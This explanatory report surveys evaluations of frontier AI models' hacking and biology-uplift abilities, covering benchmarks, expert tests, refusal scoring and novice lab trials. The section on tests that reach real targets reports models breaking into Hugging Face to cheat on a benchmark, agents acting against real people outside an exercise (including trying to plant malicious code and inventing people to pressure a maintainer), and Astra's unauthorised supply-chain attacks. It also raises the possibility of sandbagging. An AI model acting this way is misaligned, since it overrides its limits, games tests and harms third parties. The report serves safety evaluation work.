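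Zero Energy is much better evidence about real networks than The Last Ones, because nobody had left a route for the models to find. Although the network was well built, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching it, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team that noticed an intruder in the first hour might have stopped a run that needed fifteen. Zero Energy can't show whether one would have, and Astra's weaker score on evasion makes that worth testing. AISI also tested the models with their hacking safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them.

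The timing was good, at least for the newer model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The public learned the result two weeks later, on 1 December.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench also tests long attacks, and it is useful for comparing companies' models because several companies have published results on it. Epoch AI collected these results after checking with Irregular that they were comparable. Mythos Preview had an average success rate of 29.2%, and Mythos 5 had 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later reported 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Astra, which solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. Tests by two separate outside groups therefore show the jump from Sol to Astra.

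### Experts and real software

In the most realistic tests, experts give a model current, real software and have it look for flaws that nobody has reported. There is no answer key, so the experts have to decide whether each finding is genuine, how serious it is, and whether the target had all the protections it would have in ordinary use.

Irregular did this with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws. One flaw let a person without an account read and change any data in a widely used cloud database system. A narrower flaw let a phone app change or delete text messages when it only had permission to read them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the companies responsible.

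Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place, and solved none of the seven challenges that Irregular classes as "Elite".

Even in these tests, the tester picks the target and lets the model work undisturbed, whereas a criminal has to choose a victim, reach it and avoid getting caught. The results are also hard for outsiders to check, because testers can't publish the details until the software's makers fix the flaws, and after that nobody can repeat exactly the same test.

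### How OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's evidence combined benchmarks with expert assessments. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was the most obvious result, but OpenAI did not fully trust it. The model scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort the company tried, and many of the flaws were old enough for it to have learned about them in training, a problem called contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but got full marks by recalling a different historical flaw and building an attack on that one.

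OpenAI therefore made its own version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. Astra scored 39.0%, according to noze, which takes the drop from 100% on the older test to show how far that test had stopped measuring hacking ability.

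Contamination probably explains some of the drop, but perhaps not all. OpenAI describes the newer result as how often the attacker's code ran, while the ExploitBench score combines five attempts and includes credit for partial progress. The newer flaws may also be harder. For early warning, the comparison with Sol on the newer flaws matters more than either percentage, because neither model could have memorised the answers.

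Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, more directly measures the ability to find new flaws. It has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain and process untrusted material, and the software's makers knew about only one of the flaws. Astra succeeded on 10 of the challenges and Sol on one.

The expert-led work came closest to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, a set of standard tools, internet access, and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. This rule matters because human experts normally do a lot of the work in AI-assisted hacking by pointing the model to promising code and stopping it from wasting time.

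Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system. This attack starts from a user account, so an attacker would already need some access to the machine to use it.

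Whether this meets OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on how strictly one reads "many" and "hardened". Two successful expert-led tests are not many. Irregular's finding that Astra beat no fully hardened target is also in tension with OpenAI's description of its own targets as hardened. Different setups may explain part of the discrepancy. For example, Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and a great deal of computing power.

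OpenAI's conclusion still seems reasonable. Its model could find and exploit unknown flaws in a current browser within two days without expert guidance, so waiting for more examples would have been strange. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI ran the most important tests itself and, for good reasons, withheld the product names and methods. Zero Energy later provided some outside support, and also tested something closer to the other route to Critical, which is planning and running a whole attack from a broad goal. Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models.

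### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many hacking tests, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found strong support for the claim about exploits. On its combined index of about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit building, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. In Anthropic's own experiments, the model often made a target run an attacker's code, which earlier models could rarely do.

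The review also explains why the sceptics saw little difference from GPT-5.5. Some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The release of GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe is weak evidence about its ability, since harm also depends on other factors.

The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted serious flaws in the standard public catalogue from 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Records lag behind discoveries, so Epoch AI expected the count to keep growing.

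The timing fits the claim that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of free use of its models through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Companies had far more money to spend on searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security startup, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, so neither the timing nor this result settles whether Mythos Preview was much better.

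Some of Anthropic's partners were very impressed by Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the best models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. These reports are good evidence that the tools are useful, but much weaker evidence of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of its predecessors, because they don't compare the models at equal cost.

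Mythos Preview had more modest results on curl, a code library for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch AI reads this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, because curl's maintainers had reportedly used several of them before. But curl may also have had so few flaws left that even a much better model would have found little. Testing on a single, unusually clean codebase isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

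Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in this area was probably in sorting good leads from bad ones. The model can often build a working exploit, so it can check whether a suspected flaw is real before a person spends time on it. Because human checking is slow and expensive, this would matter even if the model found no more flaws than its predecessors. Curl's maintainers remarked that the four false alarms they received were not many.

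A fair test would give the old and new models the same code and the same budget, and count the real flaws each one found. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. OpenAI's later comparison of Astra and Sol on Sandbox Bench is closer to a fair test, although it counts only flaws that the model also exploited. Without such tests, a jump in the ability to find flaws may first appear in public records, after the model is already in use.

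### When a test reaches real targets

The more realistic a hacking test is, the more damage it can do if something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking the ExploitGym test broke into Hugging Face and used what they found to cheat. The cheating made their results useless as a measure of the intended skill, although the break-in was itself fairly good evidence of hacking ability.

Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI, later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This is somewhat reassuring about customers, but it does not help testers much, because they often turn such safeguards off and have to rely on isolating the test instead.

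OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August. OpenAI tested Astra with an updated version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run.

AISI had its own incident in the same month, which it described in its *Incident Report*. The institute was comparing two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented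 it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they didn't have to break out of anything to do this. It also had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with the right instructions also went outside the exercise. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

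Better-behaved models would help, but testers can't yet rely on them, because a model can apparently respect the limits in one kind of test and ignore them in another. Astra never went for the decoy targets that OpenAI set up after the Hugging Face incident. But in September, AISI found that Astra attempted unauthorised software supply chain attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

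AISI now wants testers to assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and to limit the possible damage in advance. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that each exercise has a permitted solution. Internet access is harder to deal with, because real attackers have it, so a test without it is less realistic. AISI is building controls that restrict which connections an agent can make during a range exercise, and testers will have to justify giving an agent internet access.

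## Testing biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting

Most biology tests are written questions, because testers can't let a model make a real pathogen the way they can let it attack a real browser on an isolated network. The questions are cheap and safe, and testers can give the same ones to human experts for comparison. But answering a question is very different from making a weapon, so the results need more interpretation than a successful attack on a browser does.

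### Why testers ask about failed experiments

Textbook questions would reveal little about uplift, because anyone can look up the answers. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns novices. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed).

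A protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, describes what should happen. If something goes wrong, an experienced colleague might recognise the problem at once. A model that could do the same would give a beginner working alone some of the help that a good laboratory provides.

Written tests can cover only the tacit knowledge that experts can explain when asked, which excludes skills such as keeping a steady hand or noticing that a sample looks slightly wrong.

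### From an expert baseline to an indicative threshold

An indicative threshold is a score on one test that counts as evidence, but not proof, that a model has reached a capability threshold. To set one, testers give the same questions to human experts and choose a point in their results, which are called the expert baseline. OpenAI usually chooses the 80th percentile, the score that about a fifth of the experts exceed.

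On the virology test, for example, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that score to 31% and used it as its threshold, treating it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. If OpenAI had used the average instead, the threshold would have been about nine points lower and models would have crossed it sooner.

Some of these baselines come from very few people. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so its threshold depends on the scores of the best two or three. A couple of stronger volunteers could have raised it noticeably.

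Strong experts may also be the wrong comparison. The High level is about helping novices, and a model that scores well below a top virologist could still help a novice, who may know far less than the model. A threshold set at expert level could therefore trigger a warning too late.

### Four tests of Astra

OpenAI used four question-based tests to judge whether Astra had reached the High level.

Virologists who had PhDs or were studying for one wrote and reviewed the virology test's 322 troubleshooting questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would be right about once in 16 attempts with four statements, and about once in a thousand with ten. This strict marking helps explain the experts' low average. Astra scored 55.78%,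 far above the 31% threshold.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions. Each one presents a common published protocol with a serious error added, describes what happened in the laboratory, and asks how to fix the procedure. The questions were originally multiple choice, but OpenAI had the model write short answers, which is harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the baseline. Astra scored 41.36%, below the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 54%.

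OpenAI built the tacit knowledge set with Gryphon Scientific and has never published it. Its 60 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. Some answers are so obscure that an outsider would have to track down a paper's authors to find them. Others are familiar only to people who have tried the procedure. The 80% threshold is a consensus score, based on the most common expert answer to each question. This is probably a tougher standard than an individual expert's score, because a group's most common answer tends to be right more often than a typical member's. Astra scored 63.33%.

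TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about 52 protocols. Scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used, and significantly altered several steps of any that came from a publication. They introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results. A model can't have read these protocols online, so a good score is unlikely to come from memory. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.44%.

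Astra did better on private procedures than on published ones, although the experts found the private ones harder. Memorised protocols should have helped it most on ProtocolQA, yet that was its worst test. The way the questions were written or marked may explain this. Astra scored above the expert threshold on one test and below it on the other, though both nominally measure the same skill, which is a good reason not to rely on either alone.

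### How to count a refusal

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology questions, or to answer them only in part, which lowers their scores. To correct for this, OpenAI also reports a refusal-adjusted score, which counts each refused question as correct. The adjusted score is an upper bound, because the model might have answered some of those questions incorrectly.

On the tacit knowledge set, Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 correct answers out of 60. Its refusal-adjusted score was 90%, or 54 out of 60, so the adjustment counts 16 refusals as successes. The threshold is 80%, or 48 out of 60, so the same model falls ten answers short on the ordinary score but exceeds the threshold by six on the adjusted one.

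To cross the threshold, Astra would have needed to answer at least 10 of the 16 questions it refused correctly. If it refused no others, it attempted 44 questions and got 38 right, a success rate of 86%. At that rate, it would have got about 14 of the refused questions right and passed comfortably. By guessing, it would have got about four right and failed. Astra probably had the knowledge to pass, but its success rate on the questions it attempted is an imperfect guide, because the questions a model refuses may well be more specialised.

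A third way to calculate the score is to leave out refused questions. The middle column below shows an estimate of this score based on OpenAI's two published figures, assuming that the ordinary score counts refusals as wrong answers.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out (estimate) | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 60% | 63.11% |
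| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 43% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge set | 80% | 63.33% | 86% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57% | 63.46% |

Only the tacit knowledge set changes sides. On ProtocolQA, Astra stays below the threshold even if it gets full credit for every refusal.

SecureBio, which supplied the virology questions, leaves out refusals when scoring. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points more than the first Astra. Four versions of the new model, with different safeguards, scored between about 59% and 62%. This suggests that leaving out refusals gives a fairly stable estimate of the underlying model's knowledge, at least on this test.

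The refusal-adjusted score is much less suitable for tracking progress. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so training a model to refuse more can raise its score without making it more capable. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the tests. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training.

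A helpful-only model would avoid much of the guesswork. OpenAI used one for its tests of the higher, Critical level in biology. Testing that model on the tacit knowledge questions as well would show how many of the 16 missing answers it can supply.

### When the tests stop being informative

OpenAI believes that the tacit knowledge set may be saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, and is considering retiring both. Earlier models also passed the tacit knowledge test once OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and Astra got only six questions wrong after adjustment. The test can confirm that another model is past the threshold, but it can do little to measure how far past.

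The case for retiring TroubleshootingBench is less clear, since even the adjusted score means more than a third of the answers were wrong. The highest achievable score on a test can be well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or omit information needed to answer them. The low expert scores make this plausible, but experts would also score low if the questions were just very hard.

Retiring the tacit knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench would also change the overall results. After adjusting for refusals, Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests, but it would be above on only one of the remaining two. The model would be no safer, which is one reason developers need more than a count of thresholds crossed when they combine tests into a single rating.

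OpenAI was still using TroubleshootingBench at the end of October. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, includes the test alongside ProtocolQA and the virology test.

Results for the newest models are mixed. OpenAI again rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology in November, but Mowshowitz's blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that scores on the tests for the High level fell slightly. SecureBio found modest gains in virology and knowledge of human pathogens, but lower scores in molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge, and concluded that there was no distinct jump in biological ability.

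This small fall could be chance, or the model might have refused fewer questions, which would lower the adjusted score without any loss of knowledge. Mowshowitz also raises the possibility of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, though he says he is more worried about this in general than about these particular scores.

Writing harder questions is slow, because some experts have to write and check them while others take the test to provide a baseline. The questions also have to stay private so that models aren't trained on them. SecureBio has produced an updated virology test that is harder to pass with shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which is fairly good evidence that shortcuts don't explain its high score on the old one.

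Other new tests more closely resemble ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI thinks existing tests that use charts and images selected for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that are part of everyday work.

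The GPT-6.2 system card also includes a simulation by Sequitur Research, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The model had to plan and carry out a workflow that would take several weeks in a real laboratory, using harmless organisms. It had to operate simulated instruments, interpret the data and recover from its own mistakes without human guidance. This tests troubleshooting more directly than a question does, because nobody tells the model that something has gone wrong. But OpenAI has no indicative threshold for the simulation yet, and it had none for its biology "tripwire" in 2024 either.

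### What the UK institute found

AISI has private biology and chemistry tests, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. They cover general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and interpreting the output of scientific software. AISI's December 2025 trends report gives an expert baseline of 38% for biology, from people with PhDs or equivalent experience. Models first beat this baseline at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best score was roughly 61%, about 60% higher in relative terms.

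Models improved even more on troubleshooting. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every leading model AISI tested could do so. The best scores were almost 90% higher than the expert baseline of 44%, or a little over 80%. However, AI judges mark these answers, and AISI says checking the quality of automatic marking is still a significant part of its work.

A beginner in a laboratory may find it easier to send a photograph of a problem than to describe it. AISI therefore wrote image questions on topics such as contamination, bacterial colony recognition and equipment readings. Until mid-2025, models' answers were far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. Models then beat these experts for the first time, about a year after first beating experts on written troubleshooting.

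AISI also has models write whole protocols, which AI judges score from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that the protocol lacks something essential and wouldn't work. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that a selection of them were feasible. These laboratory tests provide stronger evidence than an answer key, but they cover only the protocols that AISI selected.

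Models did less well when AISI asked them to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. They could retrieve the necessary DNA sequences from online databases, even when the instructions didn't specify which ones. But they struggled to complete the whole design, and sometimes put the pieces together in the wrong order.

EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) repeated this finding in October 2026, but AISI published it in December 2025 after testing models released no later than October of that year. It therefore provides little information about Astra. The same AISI report found that models struggled to complete multi-step attacks on simulated computer networks, and Mythos Preview completed one about four months later. Progress in biology may have been slower, but it would be unwise to assume that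 models will remain unable to put the steps together for long.

### From a correct answer to a working experiment

High scores are good evidence that a model can give specialist advice when someone describes the problem well. In a written test, an expert has decided which details matter and put them in the question. A beginner asking for help might leave out a crucial detail because it seemed unimportant, or not notice that the experiment had failed. Image questions reduce this problem, but the user still has to know what to photograph.

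A beginner is also less likely than an expert to catch a wrong answer before wasting weeks on it. GPT-6.2 Astra gets around four in ten of the virology questions wrong. The strict marking somewhat exaggerates the problem, because an answer with one error in ten statements gets no credit but could still be useful.

Real users have an advantage over testers because they can ask follow-up questions, report what happened and try again. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on ability, partly because longer sessions and new kinds of interaction could bring out more. But scores that exclude refusals or count them as correct don't show what the public can get from the model. SecureBio says this about its own results, which cover the questions a model answered and don't measure the help available with all its safeguards on.

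A user with perfect advice still has to do the physical work, and the 153-person trial found no significant effect on whether beginners finished it. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and says further trials in real laboratories may change that conclusion.

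## Trials that measure how much AI helps beginners in biology

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group an AI model, give a similar group only the internet, and compare how well they do. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. METR (2026) describes this as the question behind the largest trial of this kind.

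### How these trials work

In a randomised trial, testers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI model. The two groups are then likely to be similar in talent and experience, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model. Without a comparison group, testers could easily credit AI with successes that people would have had anyway.

The comparison group can use the internet because uplift means improvement over the resources people would otherwise have. Giving them internet access without AI has become harder because search engines now put AI answers at the top of the page, and the organisers have to block them. Most participants are beginners, because thresholds such as OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 concern people with little training.

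Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so laboratory trials use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Judges shouldn't know which group each piece of work came from, because their expectations could affect their marks. Researchers also register in advance which result will count as the main one. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report whichever looked most striking.

Participants in the first studies only had to find information or make plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews this early work. In 2023, Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists dual-use information, but it had no comparison group. RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a model from summer 2023, and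 found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI's 2024 trial with 50 experts and 50 students was also inconclusive.

Laboratory trials are much harder to run. In a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, staff with no laboratory experience did real bench work, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. The pilot had ten participants, too few to support firm conclusions.

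### The Active Site trial

The largest and longest laboratory trial, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, is the one that this Massachusetts research group ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, give the full results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

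The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. Researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks.

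Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The trial therefore measured how much help the models could give, which may be more than the public would get.

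The five tasks together modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out a dangerous project from start to finish. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The judging was unusually careful. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them, and participants used pseudonyms. The researchers registered the main measure before participants started work, and the detailed analysis plan before learning who was in which group. They lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the study ended, but before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour either group. The Frontier Model Forum,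 which represents AI developers, was one of the funders. The researchers consulted their funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
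| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A "typical" task, from a later pooled analysis | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

Hardly anyone in either group finished the core tasks, and the AI group did slightly worse. The researchers found no significant benefit from AI by the standard they had set in advance.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

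The main result is compatible with AI either hindering beginners or helping them a great deal. Its 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the lower end, AI cuts a beginner's chance of finishing to about a quarter of what it would have been, and at the upper end it multiplies that chance by more than two and a half. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%.

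The difference between the two groups also depends on very few people. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the rates would have been practically equal, and if two more had finished, the AI group's rate would have been higher.

The researchers chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of people would finish with the internet and 40.4% with AI, or about 14 and 31 people. Only five finished with the internet and four with AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with this low a success rate would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, and would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time.

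A larger trial would help, but by the standard formula it would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than four times as many as Active Site recruited.

The result for growing cells is more informative because more than half the participants succeeded. The AI group was 13.5 percentage points ahead, and a simple calculation gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 29 points. Most values in that range would mean that AI helped, and some would mean that it helped substantially. The P value of 0.059 means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a lead at least this large about 6% of the time. Narrowly missing the conventional 5% cutoff is a poor reason to treat the effect as zero.

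Among participants who attended regularly, the difference did reach statistical significance, but this finding is suggestive at best. Excluding dropouts can make the groups less comparable, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the same result from a planned analysis.

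Even a 1.4-fold benefit could compound over several stages of a project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent stages, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. The trial produced no evidence of this compounding. For the three core tasks together, the statistical model's estimated ratio was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The AI group also tended to get further before failing. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. AI users who succeeded at growing cells needed fewer attempts, and the group as a whole reached that point about six days sooner. So the models probably helped beginners get started and make progress, though the trial can't show that they helped anyone finish.

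### Beginners at a computer

A study with similar models but no laboratory work found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it.

Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, though the paper describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate. The 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, meaning successes divided by failures, and the paper labels the interval around it, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%. Multiplying the accuracy itself by 4.16 would give almost 21%, which fits the reported result less well.

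AI greatly improved beginners' scores, though from a very low starting point. On the virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI uses, beginners with only the internet scored 5.1%, about what they could have got by guessing on the shortest questions. With AI they scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. Beginners with AI also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but did worse than them on one about molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%).

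The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without science backgrounds answered all the shorter questions, switching between AI and the internet in a fixed pattern. Comparing each person's results with and without AI controls for differences in ability, but a sample of ten is weak evidence about beginners in general. Another 47 people, who had science and programming backgrounds, did the longer tasks, usually one each, with or without AI.

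Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of having trouble getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because some users may have had trouble without mentioning it. The figure comes from AI systems that read and labelled the participants' notes. Those systems also recorded AI refusals for 22% of the people working without AI, even though these people had no model that could refuse them.

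### Why the two studies disagree

The age of the models doesn't explain the difference. Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

A more likely explanation is that the computer study gave people problems that a model could mostly solve by itself. Participants could give a question to the model and submit its answer, whereas no model could do the laboratory work for anyone. The models often did better without a human. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice what beginners with AI achieved. The computer study therefore measured something close to the models' own knowledge, minus whatever people lost by asking badly or trusting wrong answers.

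Active Site's participants also had to notice what mattered and describe it, which the experts who wrote the computer questions had already done. Many didn't use the models as fully as they could have; 40% of the AI group, for example, never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from text.

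Only one of the eight sets of tests, a long virology design problem, showed no overall benefit from AI. Beginners with AI scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having AI. If so, much of the uplift in the other tests came from finding information, which is only a small part of laboratory work. But the organisers also left a required instruction out of one part of the task, so the result is weak evidence.

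Statistical differences also make the gap look wider. Each of the ten beginners in the computer study answered many questions, which makes an effect easier to detect, while eight weeks of laboratory work produced only one success or failure per person on the main measure. Comparing "4.16 times" with "1.4 times" is also misleading, because one is a ratio of odds and the other is a ratio of success rates.

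### Did beginners lack skill or good advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge one interpretation of the Active Site trial, which is that the need for tacit knowledge has been a safeguard because beginners lack the hands-on skill to succeed even when the models have enough information. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

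Assembling DNA was the one task where the internet group had the higher success rate. Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose the right materials, a problem that a model could in principle solve. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded at the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench.

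But many of the 56 had requested extra materials along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did, compared with 21% by the original count.

If all 60 had started correctly and then done as well as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful workers. Still, wrong advice seems to have been a major obstacle in this task, and better models can remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

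Beginners also have trouble catching such mistakes. In the computer study, when AI users said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory study, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more broadly in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity experts rely too much on beginners' inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this view, since more than half of the internet group grew cells on their own in eight weeks, using skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor.

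The trial's participants were also far from being able to complete a whole project. More than 90% failed to finish the core tasks, even though Active Site had provided a working laboratory and all the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain these and connect the stages that the trial kept separate. But an attacker could also practise for much longer than four hours a day for eight weeks, and could ask other people for help. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more. A laboratory trial narrows, but does not eliminate, the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real risk, which is the concern of *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026).

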